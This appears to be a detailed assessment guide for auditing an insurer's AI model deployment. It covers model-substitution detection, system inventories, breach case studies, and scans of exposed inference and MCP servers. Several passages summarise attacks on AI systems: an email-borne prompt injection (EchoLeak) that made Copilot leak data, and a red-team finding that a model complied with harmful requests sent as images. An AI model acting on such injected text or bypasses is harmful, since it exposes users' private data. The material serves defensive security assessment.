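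The 46% is good evidence that something was wrong at many endpoints, but weaker evidence about which models they were serving. In seven of the 11 cases, the match was another model from the same developer. In two of those seven, it was more expensive than the model advertised, and a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply it. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched a small open model with about 9 billion weights, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a mathematics competition, which would be remarkable for so small a model. The tool probably picked the nearest entry on its list when the real model or settings weren't there. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

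Legitimate changes to settings can also look like a model swap. With 80 samples, the auditing method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of real swaps. When the same model ran with slightly more or less randomness, the method flagged only 8% of cases, but it flagged 61% when the level of reasoning effort changed. *API-TAIL* lists other settings that providers choose, usually without documenting them, such as default instructions and repetition penalties. The assessor should therefore record a positive result in the checklist as "replies differ from the reference", and can ask the vendor about settings before suggesting a swap.

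### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

Asking the assistant which model it is cannot replace these experiments, because a language model has no reliable way to look up its own name. It produces a likely answer from its training data and any instructions it has received, and either can be misleading.

Cai and colleagues asked several models identity questions 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added one line of standing instructions that named another company's model, the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The insurer may have such a line for innocent reasons, because many companies give their assistant its own name.

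Models also misidentify themselves when nobody has disguised them. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that named the wrong model or developer, including a Microsoft model that identified itself as GPT-4. They attribute many of these errors to training on text generated by other companies' models. For example, a Llama model fine-tuned for medicine called itself an OpenAI product, although the original had named Meta. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes similar confusion about a model's version, abilities and affiliations, so the assistant's answers are no more reliable for several other items in the table.

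The errors may be hard to notice because they tend to be plausible. When *STEMMA* (2026) put models under adversarial questioning, most of the models that misidentified their developer gave its name as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An assessor would find any of the three believable as the insurer's vendor.

A model's self-description can still help as one signal among several, since a distinctive wrong answer may point to a particular model. The assessor records any identity drawn from it in the checklist as an inference.

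### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test catches 95% of swapped models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of honest services (its false positive rate). The chance that a flagged service is dishonest also depends on how common swaps are among the services tested, so it is not necessarily 95%. The table applies the test to 1,000 services of two kinds, using invented swap rates.

| | Unofficial resellers | Vendors selling directly |
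|---|---|---|
| Assumed share that swap models | 30% | 2% |
| Swapped services that the test flags | 285 of 300 | 19 of 20 |
| Honest services that the test flags | 35 of 700 | 49 of 980 |
| Chance that a flagged service swaps models | 285 of 320, or 89% | 19 of 68, or 28% |

For any starting probability *p*, the chance after a positive result is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). A positive result makes a strong case against a reseller, but a direct vendor with the same result is probably honest. With the 3% false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, the chance for direct vendors rises from 28% to 39%, still below 50%.

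A second positive from an independent test would raise the 28% to about 88%, but independence is hard to get. If an undocumented reasoning setting caused the first flag, repeating the test will probably produce the same flag, and a different test that also relies on the style of the replies may be wrong for the same reason. Evidence of another kind, such as the vendor's account of its settings or a billing record, would be more useful.

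Nobody knows what share of vendors swap models, so the assessor has to estimate the starting probability. The assessor should write down the estimate and the reasons for it, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation. For the insurer, the reasons might be that it buys directly from the developer and that its contract names the version.

### When repeated runs find nothing

The assessor may also want to know whether the vendor ever sends the insurer's requests to a cheaper model. If 3% of requests went to one, the chance of seeing no case in 100 independent runs would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So 100 runs without a case show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a month, up to about 1,500 of those answers could still come from the cheaper model.

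This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so the assessor would need about 300 runs without a case to bring it down to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the assessor would recognise the cheaper model in every reply. If a single reply reveals it only half the time, 100 clean results are consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A vendor might reroute requests only at busy times, or reroute only long ones, and 100 short questions sent at a quiet time would miss both. A service may also return a stored answer to a repeated question, in which case 100 runs could amount to one. Varying the day, time and kind of question makes the result more useful than adding more runs does.

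### From the laboratory to a live product

Most of these experiments keep the hidden model fixed. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that it stays the same during a test because updates usually take longer than a short exchange. This is reasonable for a ten-minute test, but the insurer may read the result a month later. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks in one period does not establish which model a service will supply in the next.

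*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control how the model picks its words or view the logs. An assessor who tests through the insurer's website has the same limits, so laboratory accuracy obtained with adjustable settings may not carry over. Testing through the insurer's own account with the vendor is closer to the experimental conditions.

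Testers who correctly identify a model still know little about how it will behave. In the audit of resellers, all three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The checklist therefore needs a separate item for normal behaviour.

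When a product may change overnight, detecting a change is often more practical than identifying the model again. Gao and colleagues note that their test can compare a service's replies with its own earlier ones, so it doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. The assessor could send 25 ordinary insurance questions straight to the vendor's model and save ten replies to each. The instructions and policy passages should stay fixed so that an edited policy document isn't mistaken for a new model. The insurer can then repeat the questions on a schedule and reopen the checklist items on version, routing and normal behaviour if the replies shift.

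Weekly testing needs a strict threshold. A test with a 5% false positive rate would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed, while one with a 1% rate would raise about one every two years. The stricter test will miss more small changes, so the insurer should also run it whenever the vendor announces an update.

For the insurer's large model, the version item might contain three findings. The assessor directly observed that the configuration requested a particular dated version on November 12, 2026. The vendor's replies named the same version, which counts as a statement by the vendor. A fingerprinting test pointed to the same model family, which is an inference, so the entry should also record the tool, the list of candidates, the number of questions and the date of the test.

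## System findings: case reports of overlooked components

After identifying the model, assessors still need to find out what the insurer's assistant can do, which also depends on the system layer around the model. The same large model could write birthday poems for one company and read out claim records for another. The insurer controls most of the system layer, so assessors can answer many questions about it from the insurer's records, but those records may omit a component. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, the weak point was a component around the model that an inventory could easily have missed.

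### What the system part should establish

The system part of the checklist covers nine areas, most of which need several items. SYS-04, for example, is one of several items about tools.

| Area | What to establish | Best evidence | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What standing text does the model receive, and who can edit it? | Logs of complete requests to the model | Text that tool descriptions add |
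| Filters | What does the application block or change on the way in and out? | Settings, then harmless test messages | Retrieved passages that skip the input filter |
| Retrieved sources | Which documents can the assistant search, and who can write to them? | Permission settings of the document store | Outside firms that supply documents |
| Memory | What does the assistant keep between conversations, and for whom? | The stored records | Memory that several users share |
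| Tools | What can each tool read or change? | Code of the running version, plus logs | Tools that nobody uses any more |
| Identities and tokens | Which accounts and access tokens exist, and what can each reach? | Exports from the login system and each connected service | Test accounts, and tokens that a vendor holds |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person? | Code, plus logs of approvals and refusals | Staff who approve everything |
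| Logs | Where do records of conversations sit, and who can read them? | Storage settings and access records | Copies that developers made to fix a fault |
| Outputs | Which people and programs receive the replies? | A trace of real requests | Analytics companies |

As with SYS-04, the assessor may need logs as well as code and settings. For example, the code may require staff to approve every refund, while the logs show that staff approved all 400 requests last month within two seconds each. The assessor should record both facts, because the approval point exists but probably stops very little.

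### Following one question through the assistant

The assessor traces at least one request from start to finish to find the connections between components. For example, a customer might ask whether a burst-pipe claim has been settled and whether the policy covers the damaged floor. Each step below crosses a trust boundary.

1. The question travels from the customer's browser to the insurer's application, which attaches the customer's login. Boundary: public to insurer.
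2. The application searches the document store and gets back three passages, one of them from a guide that a repair firm uploaded. Boundary: document authors to application.
3. The application sends the standing instructions, the question and the passages to the large model. Boundary: insurer to vendor.
4. The model replies with a request to use the claims tool, including a claim number. The customer or the repair firm may have influenced this request. Boundary: model to application.
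5. The MCP server looks up the claim with its own token. Boundary: tool to claims system.
6. The claim record comes back with a note that a plumber typed, and the application forwards both to the large model. Boundary: claims system to vendor.
7. The model's answer passes through the output filter to the browser, which may display links or load images. Boundary: application to browser.
8. The application logs the conversation, and a nightly job copies the log to a company that analyses customer satisfaction. Boundary: insurer to analytics company.

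The customer has the answer after step 7, so a developer describing the assistant could easily forget step 8. To avoid relying on the description, the assessor can use a test account to ask the question about an invented claim, then look for that question in each component's records. If a component keeps no records, the checklist should list the developer's statement as the source for that step.

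At step 5 of the trace, the assessor also needs to know whether the claims system checks the customer's login or only the tool's token. If it checks only the token, and the token gives access to every claim, the claim number alone determines whose record the system returns.

One trace can't reach every component. This question involves neither memory nor human approval, so a second trace might follow a returning customer's refund request.

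### Accounts and tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales-software company. The Record notes that companies typically connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where they store customer data. The connections use OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another without a password. Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The overlooked component was the set of tokens Salesloft held. With a checklist item on identities and tokens, an assessor would have listed them by asking which tokens the vendor holds and what each can access.

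A checklist item on connections has to cover every one. Google's advisory first described a theft of Salesforce data. Two days later, Google told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the attacker had also used some tokens to reach email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. An assessor who had listed only the Salesforce connection would have missed the route to email.

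The size of the theft is uncertain. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. These numbers measure different things, and some affected companies may never have made a public statement. The cause is also unclear because, as CyberScoop pointed out, Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment. The case therefore gives good reason to ask where tokens are, but it can't show which safeguard would have protected them.

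The same kind of component failed again in June 2026 at Klue, a market-intelligence company. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that an attacker got into Klue's integration infrastructure and reached customers' sales data in Salesforce and other services. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them. Their security expertise evidently didn't protect them from a weakness in a supplier's connections.

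A forgotten account can be as serious as a token. McHire is a recruitment platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, with a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reviewed it for a few hours in June 2025. They tried to manipulate the chatbot but failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies. They then found a test account with an easily guessed password and an internal interface that returned any applicant's record. Together, these gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

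The actual harm seems to have been much smaller. Based on its own records, Paradox.ai told its customers and the public that the researchers had viewed five chats containing candidates' information and that no other outsider had used the account, according to Krebs on Security (2025). With a checklist item on identities, assessors would have listed the account, and with one on tool permissions, they would have checked whose records the interface could return.

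The case also shows why a checklist item needs a named owner. A technology consultant who spoke to Communications of the ACM placed responsibility first on Paradox.ai, because it had created the account and kept it in its own environment. The article also describes McDonald's as the data controller, with its own duty to supervise vendors. The insurer could have the same problem if its former contractor left a test account on the MCP server. The developers might assume the contractor had removed it, while the contractor assumed the insurer would.

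### Copies of conversations

Asking whether a model vendor keeps prompts may not be enough, because the vendor may receive the same conversations by another route. The workplace software company Notion used the AI company Fireworks both to run models inside its product and to classify past chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand their own use of AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks exposed chat transcripts used for Insights, affecting fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces. Most of the affected workspaces' transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace, but Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had typed into the chats.

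*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks said it had no evidence that live prompts or replies had leaked, and that its service for running models stored none by default. If both statements are right, an assessor who asked only about the live service could have received a true and reassuring answer. The exposed copy would have appeared under the checklist item on outputs, which covers every company that receives conversations and for what purpose. The equivalent in the insurer's assistant is step 8.

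Two other companies traced incidents to Fireworks. The security engineer Marc David sets out their accounts in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports at least 7,870 affected people in three US states. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some records contained working credentials, and their exposure led to Cursor distributing a tampered extension for about 11 hours. The relevant checklist items are again the tokens a vendor holds and the contents of the logs. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

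The public accounts of the Fireworks breach also changed. Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets, but its November 9 update said that the attacker had reached some. Notion first heard on November 2 that the exposed data was synthetic (made up for testing), then learned four days later that it might include customers' data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that the company has more than 10,000 customers and said only that a "limited number" of accounts were affected. An assessor who relies on such a statement should record both the date it was published and the date they read it.

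In an experiment by the security firm Dragos, HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 to test what happens to prompts after they leave the user. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each prompt held a unique fake secret, such as a key to an empty account, and went to only one provider. If anyone later used the secret, the team knew which provider had received it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties used some planted keys and opened some planted web addresses. Faisal reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it, that resellers logged prompts, and that some services ignored privacy settings.

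A planted secret provides stronger evidence than a vendor's promise, but only if someone uses it. An unused secret may still be in someone's log. The assessor should therefore record "the vendor deletes prompts after 30 days" as the vendor's statement, even if a planted secret has remained unused for months.

### Components that are risky in combination

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak data it was working with, even if the user did nothing. The flaw involved no forgotten account or stray token. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's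 own default configuration exposed users* reports.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that the same flaw appears whenever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Each of these capabilities can be there for a good reason. For example, a workplace assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't read incoming email.

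The item on who can write to retrieved sources would have listed incoming email, and the item on outputs would have listed the route by which data could leave. Neither answer looks alarming alone, so the assessor would need the trace to notice that one request could involve both. If the browser that displays its replies loads images from other websites, the insurer's assistant has all three parts: private claim records, text written by repair firms and plumbers, and a connection to outside servers. The assessor can record this combination during reconnaissance without testing whether an attack works.

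### Whether to start with the system or the model

Microsoft's AI red team argues for examining the whole system in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team warns that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses. In one operation, the team found that an AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with a flaw that could have let an attacker reach the service's internal resources. Querying the model would not have revealed which version was running. The service's developers updated the program and isolated it from the network.

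The team also advises testers to begin with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards, considering what the system can do and where people use it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. For the insurer, the assessor might start with "a stranger reads a customer's claim" and list every component that handles claim records. That list would include the analytics company as well as the claims tool.

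Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) go further in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, arguing that current testing concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the people, organisations and software around them. They propose system-level work across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They also propose testing the model separately and using the results of each effort to guide the other. The retirement stage is especially useful for a checklist because old backups and connections can outlast the product that needed them. McHire's test account is a similar case, although the platform was still in use.

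Majumdar and colleagues make an argument and offer no new data. They cite Microsoft's paper to support the claim that testing is too narrow, so the two papers are not independent. They acknowledge that methods from conventional cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

There are good reasons to start with the model instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that its abilities determine which tests are worth running. For example, a small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing them would waste time. In one Microsoft test, a model usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. An assessor who didn't know that a model accepted images could miss that route entirely. A weakness in a widely used model can also affect every application built on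 it, so finding it once may help many owners.

Four of the five case studies in Microsoft's paper list a weakness in the model, such as insufficient safety training or bias, so its examples are less one-sided than its advice might suggest. Only the fifth, a video service, had a conventional software flaw. But the first four concern harmful or biased content, so the fifth is closer to the work of an assessor looking for data leaks. Five chosen examples can't show which layer has weaknesses most often, and the paper doesn't report how often the team found them in each.

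For the insurer, it makes sense to start with the model facts that are quick to find in records: the provider, the version and the input types. The assessor can then trace the system before examining the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and that it will reveal private information included in its input. Under those assumptions, the most urgent questions are which private data reaches the model and what the application does with the reply. A company that develops models has more reason to begin with behaviour, because it can retrain its models and many different systems will use them.

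### Selection, missing rates and hindsight

These incidents show that overlooked components can cause serious harm, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Carroll and Curry looked at McHire after seeing complaints on Reddit about the chatbot's odd replies. If they had found nothing, they would probably not have published a post, and a flaw affecting 64 applicants would have attracted far less attention than one affecting 64 million. The AI Incident Database's *McHire* page draws on published reports and describes the exposure with words such as "reportedly". Such a database can help an assessor find cases, but it contains few systems where nothing went wrong.

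System failures may also be more likely than model failures to become public. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the breach exposed drivers' personal data. A company whose model only gives bad answers will often have no similar duty. If system and model failures were equally common, but system failures were ten times as likely to become public, about 91% of published cases (10 out of 11) would involve the system. An assessor who divided time according to published cases would then spend too little on the model.

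Hindsight also makes overlooked components seem easier to find than they were. Before the McHire discovery, "Are there any unused test accounts?" would have been one of perhaps hundreds of reasonable questions, most of which would have turned up nothing. Paradox.ai said that nobody had logged into the account since 2019 and that its annual penetration tests had missed it. Krebs on Security also notes that the company announced two successful security audits in February 2019. But the account also dates from 2019 and may not have existed during the audits, which makes them weaker evidence of an oversight.

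If an assessor had asked Paradox.ai's developers for a list of accounts, they could easily have left out the one they had forgotten. An export from the login system would probably have included it, along with the date of its last use. The case therefore supports a checklist that specifies what evidence to collect as well as what to ask, though only experiments with testers could show whether a checklist would have led an assessor to the account.

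An assessor can reduce the effect of hindsight by writing new items in general terms and trying them on systems with no known incidents. For example, "List every account that nobody has used for 90 days" would apply to both the insurer's assistant and McHire. If the item turns up 300 harmless accounts at the insurer, the assessor learns how much work it takes to check them, which an account of a single failure would not show.

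## Infrastructure findings: scans of exposed AI services

Someone who can connect directly to the insurer's inference server or vector database can bypass the assistant, including its login and filters. The infrastructure part of the checklist therefore covers the machines, programs and accounts beneath the assistant, and where people can connect to them from. In 2025 and 2026, researchers scanned the internet for this kind of software and found much of it open to strangers. But their counts differ widely, and an assessor can answer only some of the checklist's questions by scanning from outside.

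### The infrastructure inventory

| Area | What to establish | Best evidence | What an outside scan can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference servers | Which programs run models, and who may send them requests? | Running programs and their settings | Whether they answer strangers |
| Vector databases | Which stores hold documents, and who can read them? | The database's access settings | Whether they answer without a password |
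| Notebooks | Which web pages for writing and running code are still on? | List of running machines | An open page or a login page |
| Experiment trackers | Where are the records of training runs, and do they contain passwords? | Settings and a sample of records | That the tracker exists |
| Model registries | Where are the approved model files, and who can replace them? | Permissions and change records | Little, if the registry is private |
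| MCP servers | Which machines run them, and do they ask for credentials? | Settings on servers and staff laptops | Only those with a network address |
| Gateways | Which programs pass requests to model vendors, and whose keys do they hold? | Gateway settings | Sometimes the product and version |
| Cloud storage | Who can read or change the files, backups and logs? | Permissions exported from the cloud account | Only files open to everyone |
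| Accounts | Which cloud and vendor accounts control all this? | Billing and login records | Almost nothing |
| Software versions | Which release of each program is running? | Installed-software list, file hashes | The version the program reports, if any |
| Network exposure | From where can someone connect? | Firewall rules and a test from outside | Direct evidence, for the time of the scan |
| Ownership | Who is responsible for each machine? | Asset register, billing records | The hosting company, but seldom the owner |

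For instance, the list of running machines could show an experiment tracker that a developer started for a week's trial and left on, though the insurer may believe it has none.

### Why these servers end up open

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue that exposure is a predictable result of how AI software is designed. Developers often assume their software will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. For example, Ollama, a popular free inference server, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To share it with colleagues, an operator changes one setting, and it then accepts connections from any network that can reach the machine, which can include the whole internet if there is no firewall.

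The first MCP specification, released in November 2024, did not require authentication. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth, but many MCP servers still run without authentication.

An earlier case involved Ray, software that spreads computing jobs across many machines. Its documentation was written on the assumption that a firewall would keep strangers out. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) reports that security scans left out the missing authorisation in Ray's job interface because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used this gap to run their own jobs, steal information and mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. A scan for known flaws could have found nothing wrong with these systems, so the checklist should include checking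 whether each server requires credentials, even if no flaw database lists the problem.

### What the scans counted

Researchers usually begin with a search engine for internet-connected machines, such as FOFA, Shodan or Censys, then contact some or all of the machines it lists. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA to count deployments of 15 products, and for most of those products they sent requests without credentials to a sample of the deployments. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counts Ollama servers on a single day and reports how many answered two harmless prompts. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys (covered by The Hacker News in January 2026), counts every address seen during 293 days of scanning.

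*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 28,715 possible MCP servers and kept the 7,973 that completed the protocol's opening exchange. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (Censys, 2026) used the company's own scan. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources and repeated the count four times in July.

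| Source | Date | Count | Share lacking authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | 320,102 LLM services | 0.3% to 81% of sampled services, depending on the product |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 Ollama hosts, or 10,600 without likely decoys | About 14% of the 10,600 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, to late 2025 | 175,108 Ollama hosts | No figure |
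| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 MCP servers | 40.55% |
| Censys | April 28, 2026 | 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses | No figure |
| Padilla | July 15–24, 2026 | 640 MCP servers | 23% in the one run that counted it |

The first row's range is wide because the 15 products differ so much. Of 384 sampled Ollama servers, 309 answered a request without credentials, compared with 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat interface. Weighting each product's rate by its number of services suggests that about 43% of all the services would answer such a request. Ollama accounts for roughly 94% of those, so the finding that public LLM services lack authentication is mostly about Ollama.

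Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of 414 audited MCP servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this is not the share without authentication. In the run that checked for open access, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. The true share of effectively open servers may be higher, since Padilla found that some keys were empty or easy to guess.

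Exposure appears to be growing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Censys found AI services at 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and at more than 294,000 in 2026. Censys (2026) reports a rise of over 60% in nine months. Some of the rise could come from better detection. Censys began looking for MCP servers on April 24, 2026, and its count rose from 12,520 to more than 21,000 in the eight days after April 28, probably in part because the new scan was still finding servers that were already online. This also makes its counts hard to compare with the roughly 1,000 MCP servers without authorisation that the security company Bitsight found in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

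### Why the counts differ

Published figures for exposed Ollama servers range from 10,600 to about 300,000. NewMaxx (2026) reports the highest, a May 2026 estimate by the security company Cyera.

Much of the difference comes from how long each study counted. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day, close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on one day. The two studies may therefore describe a similar number of servers at any one time. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a similar gap between the nearly 20,000 servers on Shodan and the 152,137 that another team accumulated over 362 days.

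Counts taken over a long period include servers that ran only briefly, and the same server can be counted many times. In the SentinelLABS data, 36% of hosts appeared only once, and more than half were on the networks of telecom companies, many of which change home customers' IP addresses from time to time. A home computer whose address changed every week would count as about 42 hosts in 293 days.

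Honeypots, which are fake servers that researchers or security companies set up to record who contacts them, also inflate the numbers. More than half of the 21,100 hosts were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of hosts ran at least 49 services. No host at the hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services as likely honeypots, which halved the count. This rule is sensible but rough, since it could remove a real server that runs many services and would miss a honeypot that imitates only Ollama.

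Duplicates are another problem. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name that shared just two addresses. They attribute this to automated hosting, but Censys's rule would probably have excluded both addresses. One address hosted 177 MCP services, and about 43% of MCP services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other. It is unclear whether to count such copies once or many times.

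These explanations don't account for every difference between the counts. FOFA listed 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025, about seven times the one-day count that September, and four-fifths of the FOFA listings sampled were answering requests. Given this gap, none of these totals is a good basis for estimating how likely the insurer is to have an exposed server.

### What "exposed" can mean

A reachable server may show only a login page, as most of the Open WebUI services probably did, or it may list its models but not run them. In the April 2025 sample of Ollama servers, 75% let strangers list their models and 57% let them generate text. Only about 14% of the servers Censys prompted in September replied, though some of the others may have been too slow to answer in time.

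An open server may contain nothing sensitive. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of MCP servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses.

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported a larger exposure at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where it had found a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone else had copied the data. The database ran on ordinary software for storing and analysing logs, so a search for AI products could easily have missed it. None of the 15 products that Hou and colleagues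 counted is a database server.

For the insurer's inference server, "exposed" should therefore be split into separate findings on whether a stranger can connect, what the server reveals, whether it will run a model without credentials, and what data it holds. Each finding needs a date. In Padilla's study, 193 of 464 MCP servers (42%) were missing from the next scan three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hurried deployment, but a server that was briefly down or slow to respond would also have counted as missing.

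### Who probes exposed servers

Elzer and colleagues ran four fake Ollama servers from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. The servers ran no model and gave prepared or simple rule-based replies. They logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of the requests were only for information such as the software version or the list of models. Most requests to use a model were trivial, such as simple sums, and were probably sent to check that a real model was there. Requests from 45 addresses were attempts to make the servers download models, and others were attempts to read private files or start cryptocurrency mining.

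The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. A single address sent one honeypot 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total for all four, while a typical address sent two or three. Some visitors were harmless, since legitimate research scanners also contact such servers. The study shows what strangers try on an open server, but not how often they succeed, because the honeypots had nothing real to steal.

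Hammouchi and Lenzini designed a honeypot that imitates 14 kinds of AI service, including MCP servers, notebooks and gateways. They expected five kinds of visitor: simple scanners, people cataloguing servers, people trying stolen keys, attackers exploiting particular flaws, and AI agents that work through several steps. They assumed, without measuring it, that the more sophisticated kinds would be rarer. In a first deployment, the honeypot captured a program for stealing cloud credentials, sent from three sources.

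Their design also shows that an inference server's log can look complete without identifying who connected. With a common way of running software in containers (isolated packages that share a machine), the log records the same internal address for every visitor. Before relying on the log, the assessor can connect from a known address and check that this address appears.

The insurer can also look for probes in its own web logs. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes visitors searching for MCP servers and for AI tools' settings files. It advises that any request for an MCP server on a site without one is reconnaissance. Such a request does not show that anyone got in.

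### How AI-Infra-Guard recognises software

After finding a server, the assessor needs to know which program it runs and whether that version has known flaws. AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's open-source scanner, can check both. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner requests several pages from the server and compares the replies with fingerprint rules. A rule can match particular text in a page, details in the HTTP headers, or the product's browser icon. If a rule matches, the scanner makes another request to find the version number. It then checks the product and version against its vulnerability rules, most of which give the range of versions that a published flaw affects.

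The scanner has 107 fingerprint rules and 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components. Yang and colleagues point out that these counts describe its scope, not its effectiveness. They expect almost no false positives for the patterns in the rules, but they give no measured error rate in their account of infrastructure scanning.

Tests of other tools suggest that recognising a product can be quite reliable, but recognising a usable flaw is harder. When Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of their confirmed MCP servers by hand, only one was something else. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* reports that only 4.1% of the flaws AI identified in MCP server code were exploitable. That figure comes from AI reading source code, so it doesn't apply to AI-Infra-Guard's fixed rules, but it is a reason not to count suspected flaws as real ones. The insurer could measure the scanner's accuracy by running it on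 a test network of known products and versions, then counting its misses and false reports.

Version numbers are a likely source of error. To match a version to a flaw, the scanner has to determine which of two versions is newer, but AI projects often use labels that don't sort in the usual way. AI-Infra-Guard first converts each label to an ordinary number, which can lose information.

| Reported version | How the scanner reads it | Possible error |
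|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0rc1, a test version issued before 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | If the final release fixed a flaw, the test version seems fixed too |
| "latest" | Newer than any release | A copy installed a year ago seems to have every fix |
| b7824, a build number | 7824 | It seems newer than every ordinary version if a rule uses those |
| Nothing | 0 | It seems older than every fix, which causes false alarms |

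A correct version number can also give false reassurance. NewMaxx describes a serious Ollama flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The fix came out on February 25, 2026, but the release notes didn't identify it as a security update. The flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier, until April 28, so a scanner that relied on published flaws would probably have missed it on an unpatched server in March. The assessor should record the date of the scanner's rules with every clean result.

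### Verified, version-based and inferred findings

Yang and colleagues sort the scanner's findings into three tiers. A finding is verified if the scanner confirms the exposure, for example by requesting a settings file that should be private and checking that the reply has the expected contents. It is version-based if the reported version falls within the range that a flaw affects. It is inferred if the scanner has recognised the product but has not matched its version to the flaw.

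Only 87 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules have no version condition. But when the scanner can't find a product's version, it also reports other flaws based on the product's identity alone, to avoid missing any. Components have an average of 19 rules each, so one server that hides its version could produce about 19 inferred findings even if it is fully up to date.

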